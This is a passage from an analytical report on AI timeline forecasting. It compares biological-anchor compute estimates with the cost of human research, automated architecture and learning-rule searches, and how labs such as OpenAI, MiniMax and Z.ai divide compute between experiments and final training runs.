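The table also assumes that every bit comes from the result of a full run, but researchers get most of theirs with less computation, by reading about brain anatomy, doing mathematics, and trying ideas on small models. Byrnes mentions the U-Net, a network for dividing an image into regions, whose inventor presumably thought about what structure would suit the problem and then adjusted it by trial and error. At 40 bytes a line, a thousand lines of code take up 320,000 bits. Code is repetitive, so it contains less information than that, but the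 programmer chooses most of it without any training run.

Training data can supply much of the rest. According to Byrnes, AlphaStar's training drew on many gigabytes of information from the games it played. One gigabyte is 8 × 10^9 bits, which is more than the genome contains. A developer doesn't have to write down what a face looks like if the model can learn it from photographs. The gap between 400 bits and the genome's 6 × 10^9 is a good reason to reject a blind search that restarts from nothing, but only a weak reason to reject combining human design with learning from data.

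### The computation in researchers' brains

Human research also involves computation, though a developer pays for it through salaries. Suppose that 10,000 researchers work on the problem for 3 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten years. (The number of researchers is an assumption.) Then:

10,000 researchers × 3 × 10^8 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s = 3 × 10^27 FLOP

This is six times the estimate for Grok 4's training, but more than 13 orders of magnitude below the total for evolution. A million researchers working for a century would raise the figure to 3 × 10^30 FLOP, which is still more than 10 orders of magnitude below that total. Including the researchers' computer experiments doesn't close the gap, because even 1,600 training runs the size of Grok 4's would add only 8 × 10^29 FLOP.

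Research therefore can't replace evolution by doing a similar amount of computation. In the ten-year example, each operation in a researcher's brain has to achieve as much as about 3 × 10^13 operations in the brains of evolving animals. This is more plausible than it sounds, because nearly all of evolution's computation went into the everyday behavior of worms, and very little of it tested a better way to learn. Researchers can also work out why a design failed, change ten things for one reason and share the result, while natural selection acts only through differences in how many offspring animals leave.

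The comparison is seriously limited because the 10^41 FLOP went into a search that succeeded, whereas the 3 × 10^27 FLOP would go into an effort that might fail. Nobody knows whether 10,000 people working for ten years would find an algorithm that learns as well as a child. Counting research in FLOP also obscures how many years it takes, which matters most for the forecast date. If the researchers needed a hundred years instead of ten, their brain computation would rise by only one order of magnitude, but the forecast date would be 90 years later.

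For a forecast, the relevant computation is what a developer still has to do. This excludes the evolution of human researchers, which doesn't have to be repeated, even though their ability to design anything depended on the same 10^41 FLOP. Counting that computation would make human research seem to have saved nothing, though it would be fair to count it if the question were how often intelligence arises on other planets.

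The computation evolution used matters only where someone has to repeat part of the work. For example, a model may have to learn what a face looks like because no researcher can copy that knowledge from brain to code, but the training run's FLOP already include the computation for that learning.

### Cotra's case for an automated search

Cotra kept an automated search in the forecast because human-written learning algorithms need so much data. Gradient descent applies the same kind of update to every piece of data, while a person can reason about what a new fact implies and change only the relevant beliefs. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically more data-efficient, so Cotra did not expect them to write a human-level replacement by hand.

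A model that learned slowly would not be enough to make the economy grow ten times faster, the change Cotra was forecasting, because the model could not rely on having seen everything in training. If it did this by taking over a wide range of jobs, it would have to pick up new skills at work about as quickly as a person. It might instead speed up research on some other powerful technology, but it would then have to learn a new field with little human help, because human researchers couldn't keep up.

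Cotra's best guess was that evolution had improved learning itself. Over hundreds of millions of generations, selection could act on the brain's structure, what holds an animal's attention, how the brain develops in childhood and how synapses change. A developer might get a similar result through meta-learning. In one possible setup, many copies of an agent must compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for subjective years at a time. OpenAI had tried something similar on a very small scale with teams of agents playing hide-and-seek, and the teams developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them.

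This claim is much weaker than the claim that developers must repeat evolution, because gradient descent would do the searching. The disagreement with Byrnes is about who or what designs the fast learner.

Byrnes replied that the meta-learning research he knew of adjusted the settings of algorithms people had designed, rather than producing new ways to learn, and that any exceptions had not led to the best systems. He also argued that we can't infer what the next algorithm can do from slow progress on existing ones. GPT-3 did not exist in 2015 because nobody had yet invented the transformer, the network design behind it. This second argument is reasonable over several decades but weaker over the two to five years that Cotra's definition allows.

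Byrnes also thought it would be hard to train a model that both knows a great deal and learns quickly. A model that has to answer questions about a biology textbook can succeed by learning from the textbook during the test or by already knowing its contents. The more it already knows, the less training selects for the ability to learn. Evolution avoided this problem because a genome is too small to store the textbook. Byrnes took this as another reason to expect online learning.

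### Learning abilities that nobody wrote

By 2026, developers had done some of what each of them expected. As Byrnes expected, people designed the main methods, including gradient descent, the transformer and reinforcement learning, although AI systems were doing a growing share of the research. But the procedure a model uses to work out the rules of an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game developed inside the model during training, without a programmer writing it.

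Byrnes had considered the possibility that an automated search would produce a program with both broad knowledge and its own way of learning more. He thought it unlikely but called this probably the weakest link in that part of his argument. He also noted that GPT-3 already had some of this ability. The conflict between knowing and learning turned out not to be a complete obstacle, probably because text is full of names, rules and events that a model hasn't memorised, so learning from earlier text helps it predict the next word.

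Byrnes's own rule helps to explain the result. He recommends automated design for algorithms that take little computation to run and may be very complicated. Learning inside a conversation fits that description. It takes seconds or minutes, and gradient descent can test and improve it billions of times during a single training run. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computation, so searching over training algorithms does too.

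The outcome also supports Cotra's view that a hand-written method could find a faster learner, but it doesn't support the long-horizon median of 10^38 FLOP, because models acquired at least some ability to learn quickly in training runs far smaller than that.

People still disagree about how far this ability extends. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, a revision of a series by Byrnes, argues that language models are not AGI (artificial general intelligence) and that focusing on their "book smarts" hides large gaps in their ability to plan and carry out long projects. The gaps have been shrinking. In early 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* described models as handling tasks that take people hours, approaching a full day. In November, the evaluation organisation METR reported that public models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to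 27 hours. But a model that learns only in its context window loses what it has learned when the window closes, unless something else saves it.

The search for this fast learner took place during the training run, so its success doesn't show how much searching the researchers did separately to find the training method.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, doubted that any of these totals could help forecast AI timelines. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is an imaginary dialogue with several generations of forecasters, including Open Philanthropy. It mainly argues that researchers who invent and train new programs use computation "so utterly differently from evolution" that we can't learn anything about one amount from the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI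 as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Yudkowsky thinks comparing operations seems more sensible than comparing watts only because we know less about how brains and future AI systems use operations.

On this view, the date depends on how much computation is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computation they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computation but have little idea about the other two. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match the brain's speed. Supercomputers reached the speed he had forecast by 2008, but there was still no human-level AI in 2010.

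Yudkowsky also points out that methods change quickly. The winning entry for the 2007 Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models. A researcher today would probably put that computation into one larger model, but larger networks didn't help much at the time. A forecaster in 2006 could hardly have estimated how much computation it would take to train huge networks by gradient descent, because gradient descent did not yet work on deep networks.

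Yudkowsky thought the direction of the error was predictable, because people keep learning and rarely forget. Someone in 1960 with unlimited computation and little understanding might have had to run an evolutionary contest between programs, which would have taken about 10^43 operations, his figure for evolution from an earlier argument. Gradient descent had since reduced the requirement by roughly ten orders of magnitude, bringing it closer to the computation done by a single brain, and he expected later methods to reduce it further. But he warned against using this trend to calculate a date, and he granted that his objections to the method did not by themselves show that AI would come early.

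Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, answered that the forecast did not depend on developers using the methods of 2020. He thought its totals worked better as rough upper limits, because by the time someone could afford to build transformative AI by an expensive route, someone would probably have built it by that route or a cheaper one. He accepted that evolution's total computation was a poor median, but thought it still had some relevance because people could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. He replied to the comparison with 20 watts that he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI performance had risen steadily with power use and had reached insect-like abilities at insect-like levels of power. He thought AI performance had roughly that relationship with computation.

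A reader objected that human research and evolution may not explore the same designs. Karnofsky acknowledged that comparing them involved guesswork, but said this difference doesn't refute the guess that human research will need no more searching than evolution did.

 An upper limit holds only if the expensive route would work at all, which Lin's objection to the evolution total puts in doubt.

Chess gives some evidence about how much improved methods can reduce the computation a task needs. *Biological Anchors* reports Paul Christiano's finding that modern chess software could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computation the winner used. Faster hardware mattered more at that fixed level of play, cutting the cost by a factor of well over 1,000. But no realistic amount of computation would have brought the old software up to the standard of 2015.

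Mark Xu suggested an explanation in the same discussion. Each algorithm has a range in which extra computation improves it, and beyond that range the gains fall off steeply. New algorithms use computation somewhat more efficiently, but they also extend the range. A total such as 10^38 FLOP is therefore informative only if the methods it assumes can use that much computation.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the kind of shift Yudkowsky expected had not occurred by 2026, and that AI performance had mostly kept improving predictably with computation without it. The main surprise was that, from about 2024, models improved by spending more computation on each answer. Yudkowsky had also suspected that a scaled-up version of the exact GPT design would level off at about what people then expected of GPT-4. Later models went well past that level, but developers had also changed the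 training, so the results don't show whether the original design would have leveled off.

However, Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error. Over six years, the 30% annual improvement in algorithms that Cotra assumed reduces the computation needed by a factor of about 5, while the later estimate of 200% reduces it by a factor of about 730. Researchers achieved the faster progress mostly by improving neural networks and gradient descent, not by replacing them. It also fits Karnofsky's reading of the totals as upper limits, although nobody can know how far below those limits transformative AI will fall until it arrives.

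## What automated search for algorithms costs

A search that gives every candidate a full training run, like the 16-way search described earlier, would take decades. Real automated searches avoid this by giving most candidates a tiny fraction of a full run. Developers have used them for about ten years to improve parts of AI systems, and the compute these searches took is the most direct evidence of how much an automated outer loop adds to training compute.

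### How the loop works

*Hierarchical Representations for Efficient Architecture Search* (2017) describes a simple version, in which a program looks for good network designs. It begins with a population of random designs, trains each from scratch for a fixed number of steps and scores the result. Then it repeats three steps:

1. It draws 5% of the population at random.
2. It copies the best design in that sample and makes a random change to the copy.
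3. It trains and scores the copy and adds it to the population.

The program never removes a design, but better ones win more of these contests and leave more copies.

Other searches replace the random change with a better-informed method, such as a second network that learns which designs tend to score well. The improvement can be modest. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) compared a search of this kind with random choice, using the same amount of compute for each. The guided search found a design that was more accurate by a little over one percentage point. Random choice did so well partly because people had already limited the search to sensible designs.

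The cost depends on N × f, the size of the search in full runs. If 10,000 candidates each get 0.01% of a full run, the whole search takes as much compute as one full run:

10,000 × 0.0001 = 1

Developers have several ways to make f this small. They can test each idea on a smaller network, a smaller dataset or both. They can stop a trial early if it's going badly. They can also let candidates share parameters, by training one large network that contains all the candidate designs as parts, so that a new candidate starts with parameters that already work fairly well. Or they can train a design at several small sizes, fit a curve (a scaling law) to the results and use it to predict how a large version would perform.

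Many searches combine these methods in stages. A developer might test 10,000 candidates using 0.01% of a full run's compute for each, then the best 100 at 1% and the best five at 20%. Each stage uses as much compute as one full run, so the whole search uses as much as three full runs.

### Architecture search

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) made this kind of search well known. One network wrote descriptions of other networks and was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how accurate those networks were. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best design had an error rate of 3.65%, which was 0.09 percentage points lower than that of the previous best network of a similar kind. It was also 1.05 times as fast.

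Zoph and Le's search used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for three to four weeks, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018). That is 16,800 to 22,400 GPU-days for a very small improvement. The computation required then fell quickly. *NSGA-Net* (2018) lists a method with shared parameters that needed one GPU for less than 16 hours. The method in *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) produced a network with an error rate of 2.82%, using at least 100,000 times fewer GPU-hours than Zoph and Le. Some of that reduction came from a faster GPU and a narrower set of allowed designs, but most of it came from not training every candidate separately.

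The Evolved Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2019, applied evolutionary search to the transformer. The program tried 15,000 candidates on a translation task and stopped more than 13,000 of them at the first checkpoint. Only the best continued to 240,000 training steps. Training every candidate that long would have taken 3.6 billion steps, and early stopping reduced the total to 979 million, a factor of 3.7. The resulting design trained about 1.3 times as fast as the original transformer at the same quality.

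### A mistaken estimate and its correction

This search became a famous example of wasteful computing because of Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. They estimated that it had released 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes, including fuel. The calculation went as follows:

- A complete training run was 300,000 steps, so 979 million steps equalled about 3,263 complete runs.
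- The large version of the transformer took 84 hours to train on eight GPUs.
- 3,263 runs × 84 hours ≈ 274,000 hours on eight GPUs, which would cost $0.9 million to $3.2 million to rent.

But the search tested designs on a small stand-in task, not by training large transformers, and scaled up only the best ones afterwards. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021), which the researchers behind the search co-wrote, found that the estimate was 18.7 times too high for an average data centre. It was 88 times too high for Google's own, more efficient data centre, where actual emissions were 3.2 tonnes instead of 284. The paper acknowledged that the details needed for a correct estimate were scattered across several parts of the original paper.

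Strubell and colleagues also listed a much lower figure for the same search on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. They based it on the training time of the smaller transformer and got 32,623 hours, or 1,359 days on one chip, at a cost of $44,000 to $147,000. Patterson and colleagues report that the real search used 200 chips for 6.8 days, which is 1,360 chip-days. The higher figure was based on the right number of steps but on the wrong assumption that each step trained a large model.

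Journalists also wrongly presented the figure as the cost of training a single model. Developers run such a search once for a type of problem and can then use the resulting design in many models.

The corrected search took 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP. That is enough compute for more than 3,000 complete runs of the small model, but less than 1% of the 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A forecaster therefore has to say which run counts as the full one before calling a search large or small. Patterson and colleagues report that in another automated search, the exploration took about as much compute as the final training, so N × f was about 1.

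Searches that people run by hand can be just as large relative to the model. Strubell and colleagues examined the logs of one of their own projects, which developed a program that analyses the grammar of sentences. Over six months they ran 4,789 training jobs, which took about 240,000 GPU-hours. Training the model once takes 120 GPU-hours, so the project used as much compute as 2,000 final runs. That is affordable when a run costs around $100, but nobody could pay for 2,000 runs at the scale of GPT-3.

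Researchers continued to search for better transformers for a while. *Primer* (2021) reports a search that took 1,146 TPU-days, slightly less than the Evolved Transformer's. Language models that write code have since largely replaced this approach. In the older searches, people had to list every change the program was allowed to make. A language model can rewrite almost any line, and its training data includes some information about what has worked before.

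### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind at Google DeepMind. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any new version. The system picks a promising earlier version from a database, shows it to a language model along with other good attempts, and asks for an improvement. It runs and scores the new version, then stores it in the database. Scoring starts with easy tests, and only versions that do well go on to harder ones.

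Better proposals reduce the number of trials a search needs. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system with smaller language models, needed millions of proposals and could spend at most 20 minutes on one processor testing each. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, so it can use around 100 hours of computing for each test.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result for AI training is a faster kernel, a small program that controls how a chip carries out one operation. When Google trains its Gemini models, the chips divide huge matrix multiplications into tiles, and the best tile sizes depend on the hardware. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing tile sizes that made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had written, which cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. The work took days, compared with several months for engineers.

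People had already chosen nearly everything else. The kernel still performs the same multiplication, and the network's design and learning method did not change. The case fits Byrnes's rule that automated search suits programs that run quickly and have fiddly details, because timing a kernel takes very little computation. The gain makes computation cheaper but doesn't change the FLOP count in a forecast, since the training run performs as many operations as before.

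Novikov and colleagues give the feasible cost of a test but no total for a search, so any total is a guess. Suppose 5,000 candidates each get 100 hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s:

5,000 × 100 × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s = 7 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 0.14% of the estimate for Grok 4's training. The language model's own computation adds little. Even if each proposal takes 10^17 FLOP, enough to process 100,000 tokens at 10^12 FLOP each, 5,000 proposals take only 5 × 10^20 FLOP.

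The FLOP total leaves out the work of setting up the search. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems spent many months finding out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions, because many requirements became clear only after the first results. Access to the largest models seems to matter less than this setup work. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

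### Discovering a learning rule

AlphaEvolve's kernel search did not change the learning method, but Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind, reported in *Nature* on a search for a reinforcement learning method. Human researchers normally write the rule that determines how an agent's parameters change after it sees the results of its actions. In this search, the rule was a neural network that began with random parameters, so at first agents that used it learned nothing useful.

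Hundreds of agents then played different games, all learning by the same rule. The program calculated how a small change to each of the rule's parameters would have affected the agents' performance, and adjusted the rule accordingly. This method provides far more information per trial than choosing the best of 16 candidates, but it takes more computation per trial because the program has to trace each effect back through the agents' learning.

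The search produced the first version of the rule using 57 Atari games. This version also worked well in two other families of games that the search had not used. A second version came from 103 environments, and both were tested on further unfamiliar games. Across these tests, the rules matched or beat the leading human-written rules. They also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than those in the search, so in this case the results of small trials carried over to larger ones.

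People still chose the games, the general form of the agents, the information the rule received and the method for improving it, but they didn't write the rule itself. The agents also made predictions whose meaning nobody had specified, and the search turned these into useful signals, such as signs that a large reward was close. The rule is an exception to the history Byrnes described, in which people invented every well-known learning algorithm. It is also a small example of the meta-learning that Cotra expected, though it has been shown to work only in games, not in training large language models.

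### Agents that run experiments overnight

*Autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), released in March 2026, is a much simpler search that runs on a single GPU. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and checks how well it predicts unseen text. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it discards the change and tries something else. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or around 100 in a night.

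The agent may change the network's structure and size, the hyperparameters and the optimizer. It may not change the training data, the tokenizer or the test. It starts with a good modern transformer and instructions written by a person.

The website Data Science Dojo describes a two-day run in which Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes and found around 20 that helped, although Karpathy had already spent a lot of time improving the code. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a five-minute trial takes 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP, and 700 trials take 8 × 10^19. VibeCodeHQ, another secondhand source, reports that all 20 changes also helped a model with 24 layers, twice as many as the model in the search. This is encouraging, but doubling the layers is a small step when a training run the size of Grok 4's takes about four billion times as much compute as one of these trials.

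### The compute behind 36 innovations

These searches started from designs that already worked. The best source on how much compute it took to invent the main parts of a modern language model is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used. This avoids counting ideas that were popular among researchers but didn't end up in important models. For each innovation, he added up the compute for every model trained in the original paper, including those that served only as comparisons.

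| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP for the experiments in the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 |
| AdamW | Adjusts parameters during training | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| Transformer | Network design | 4 × 10^19 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps signals inside the network at a stable size | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| FlashAttention | Reduces the movement of data within a chip | 6.2 × 10^20 |
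| ZeRO | Divides a model's training among many chips | Negligible |

A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations. Many of these perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check them without training a whole model, though they may still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, for example, used chips with a combined speed of 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, equal to about 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

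About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2, roughly 10^21 FLOP. But among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the total rose by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). If this continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, or 0.2% of the estimated compute for Grok 4.

The totals include only published experiments and leave out failed ideas, early attempts, later tests at larger scale and anything companies kept secret. Barnett therefore calls them a lower bound on the compute researchers used. An innovation could have needed less than these totals, because researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully.

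These totals omit failures, which matters when comparing them with automated searches. The Evolved Transformer search used over 70 times as much compute as the published experiments behind the transformer itself and produced a much smaller improvement. But the search's total includes all of its thousands of failed candidates, while the transformer's includes almost none. If unpublished work had used 1,000 times as much compute as the published experiments, the transformer would have taken 4 × 10^22 FLOP, more than ten times as much as the automated search. Even that would be less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

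### When small trials mislead

All of this assumes that small experiments identify the designs that work best at full size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how the benefit of an innovation, measured as a compute-equivalent gain, changes with scale. If the old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and the new one needs a tenth as many, the gain at C is 10.

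Most changes gave about the same gain at every size tested. A modern transformer and one without four improvements made since 2017 improved at nearly the same rate as compute increased. Most of the individual changes gave gains of less than 2x. The gains also overlapped. Together, all the changes tested, including the switch to the transformer, gave a gain of 7.9x over an LSTM, an older kind of network, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7x. A search that tests each idea alone and multiplies the results will therefore overestimate the combined gain.

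By contrast, the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers grew with scale. For the modern transformer, the gain was a factor of 7.9 at the level of performance a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, 29 at a better level, and about 77 at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which was typical in 2023, gives a factor of 352 for the switch to an early transformer alone.

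The gain grows because the two curves have different slopes. A model's avoidable error falls roughly in proportion to C^(−a), where a larger exponent a means faster improvement. Setting the errors of the old and new methods equal gives

gain(C) = k × C^(1 − a_old/a_new)

where k is a constant. If the ratio of the exponents is 2/3, the gain is proportional to the cube root of C, and a million times more compute makes it 100 times larger. Suppose a new design has a gain of 0.5 at 10^18 FLOP, so that it needs twice as much compute as the old one. At 10^24 FLOP its gain is 50. An automated search with trials of 10^18 FLOP would throw it away.

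This example is hypothetical, and Gundlach and colleagues raise such reversals only as a possibility. Small trials underestimated how valuable the transformer would become, but it already beat the LSTM in their smallest comparisons. Its inventors needed only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP of published experiments to show that it was better. The findings also rest on models with fewer than 30 million parameters. The 2023 figure comes from extending the fitted curves by several orders of magnitude, so small errors in the exponents would change it a lot. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them at large sizes.

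A scaling law fitted to small experiments can be wrong, even though fitting one is supposed to protect developers from misleading small trials. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI studied how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data, and their results favoured larger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. The two rules give similar results at the sizes the first study tested but diverge beyond them. Later work traced the 2020 error partly to the small size of the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023.

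The transformer and this correction together account for 88% of the improvement that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct at 2023 scale, measured in orders of magnitude. The searches that use the least compute are therefore best at finding the kind of change that has contributed least. Five-minute trials can find 20 small improvements that work at any model size, but they can badly underestimate one that needs a large model.

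A developer can compare slopes by training each design at several sizes, and the smaller runs add little compute. Runs of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units take 1,111 units in total, only 11% more than the largest run alone. The total therefore depends mostly on how large the largest run has to be. In the staged search described earlier, testing 10,000 candidates took three full runs' worth of compute. If the developer can't rank the designs from trials at 0.01% of full size and has to start all 10,000 at 1%, that stage alone takes as much compute as 100 full runs, or 2,000 if they have to start at 20%.

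The developer can reduce this cost by testing fewer candidates, but then each one has to be a better guess. Even a successful search may not help immediately. In one model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), better algorithms improve AI only as long as developers have enough training compute to use them, so an automated search could find excellent algorithms years before anyone can afford a large enough training run to benefit from them.

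## How AI developers divide compute between experiments and final training runs

AI companies run many searches for algorithms at once and rarely disclose the size of any of them. They sometimes disclose their research compute, which is all the computation they use to make models: experiments, data generation, models they never release, and the final training runs of released models. Research compute excludes inference, the computation that finished models use to answer customers. Subtracting the final training runs from research compute gives an upper limit on the compute used by all the searches together.

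### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending between experiments and final training runs in 2024. It used reports in The Information and The New York Times, which were based on documents that OpenAI had shared with investors. According to these reports, OpenAI's spending that year included $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and a $1 billion charge for research compute whose cost was being spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion of actual spending on research compute. It then combined this with the training figure, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates the two. This gave $5 billion for research compute out of a total of about $7 billion.

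For the final runs, Epoch AI looked at models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. The period starts later than the spending because a company pays for a run some months before the model comes out. GPT-4.5 was by far the largest. Satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and an outside estimate suggested that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The run probably took 90 to 165 days, and renting a chip cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. With the geometric middle of each range, the cost is

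63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

For the other models, such as GPT-4o, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it into dollars. All the final runs cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of spending on research compute.

The estimate is rough. The GPT-4.5 run cost $130 million if every input is at the low end of its range, and $1.2 billion, or 24% of research compute, if every input is at the high end. The guess about the $1 billion charge matters less. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over four years, research compute was $7 billion and the final runs took 7% of it. If the charge equalled the year's actual spending, they took 12%. The investor documents also used projections for the last quarter of 2024. Even so, OpenAI clearly spent most of its research compute on something other than the final runs.

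### MiniMax and Z.ai

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, extended Epoch AI's work to two Chinese developers. MiniMax and Z.ai joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and disclosed their spending on research compute in their filings. Denain and Wu still had to estimate the final runs, mostly from the number of operations behind each published model:

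cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining on a chip with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. Across the full range of their assumptions, the same run costs between $12 million and $56 million. These figures are plausible for models of the period. In 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

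One divided by the final runs' share gives a multiplier, the amount of research compute for each unit spent on final runs.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Final runs' share | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4 |

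OpenAI spent about nine times as much compute on other research as on final training runs, Z.ai seven times as much, and MiniMax three and a half times as much. These ratios are upper limits on N × f, the size of the search measured in full training runs. OpenAI's ratio is more than double the limit of four final runs in Cotra's budget.

The MiniMax share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training compute the company did not publish. Denain and Wu estimate that its training cost $18 million, with a 90% confidence interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, almost the same as Z.ai's. This understates the share for MiniMax's other models, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves its experiments in the total. Hailuo earned about a third of MiniMax's revenue. If it also used a third of the research compute,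 the final runs of the other models took about 18% of the remainder.

Z.ai's figure covers payments to outside computing services but not the cost of hardware that Z.ai owns. Including that hardware would raise research compute and probably lower the share, although the company seems to do most of its training on rented machines.

### What the other research compute pays for

Only some of the research compute used outside final training runs goes to the outer loop, the search for algorithms. The clearest case is a scaling test on small versions of a design. Other trials in this loop include experiments with ideas that never reach a large model and "derisking runs", which are meant to catch problems before an expensive run begins.

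To produce synthetic data, a developer has an existing model write text or solve problems, then trains a new model on the results. Generating the data counts as part of the inner loop, even though it happens before the final run, because a developer who already knew the best design and settings would still need the data. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the harder question of whether a small model's training compute should also include the compute used to train the large model that generated its data.

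Unreleased models can also count as either experiments or final training runs. A large model that disappoints its developers is a failed experiment, but a company may keep a successful one for its own use. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) records how well Anthropic's models predict text, and includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model is the strongest Anthropic uses internally. Under Epoch AI's method, its training would count as "other" research compute, even though it produced a finished model. If Anthropic later released the model, the same compute would count as a final training run.

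The rest includes basic research, some of which has no direct connection to the next model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing how compute is allocated. For the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute and AI-driven research about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The company cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute understates the effort (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). A single week is also a poor guide to a year because the shares change whenever a large run starts or ends.

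No public source divides the remainder between search and everything else, and the division greatly affects how search compares with training. If OpenAI used a third of its other $4.5 billion to generate data for released models, counting that $1.5 billion as training would raise the cost of training to $2 billion and leave $3 billion for search. Search would then cost 1.5 times as much as training, instead of nine times.

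Barnett's totals for published experiments are another reason for caution. About half of the innovations in that study needed no more than 10^21 FLOP. At half the utilisation in the example above, OpenAI's $4.5 billion would buy about 10^27 FLOP, a million times as much. Published experiments on a few dozen good ideas therefore account for almost none of that spending. Most of it must have gone to failed ideas, tests at larger scale, unpublished work and uses other than search.

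The multipliers also measure spending, while biological anchors are in FLOP. Chips sit idle between experiments and while researchers fix failed jobs, so a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training. If OpenAI's experiments and other work had half the utilisation of its final runs, nine times the spending would buy less than five times the operations, and its multiplier in FLOP would be about 6 instead of 10.

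### Companies that follow others

A company behind the frontier should be able to skip some of the search for algorithms. It can read papers, hear rumours about what worked, or infer from a leading model's behaviour how its developers built it. It can also train on that model's answers, which is called distillation. Even knowing that something is possible saves work, because the company can stop testing alternatives.

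Followers should then spend a larger share of research compute on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused the company of a distillation campaign that extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Weak evidence suggests that Z.ai also learned from Claude. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, and the uncertainty about Hailuo alone could account for most of the difference between MiniMax and the others.

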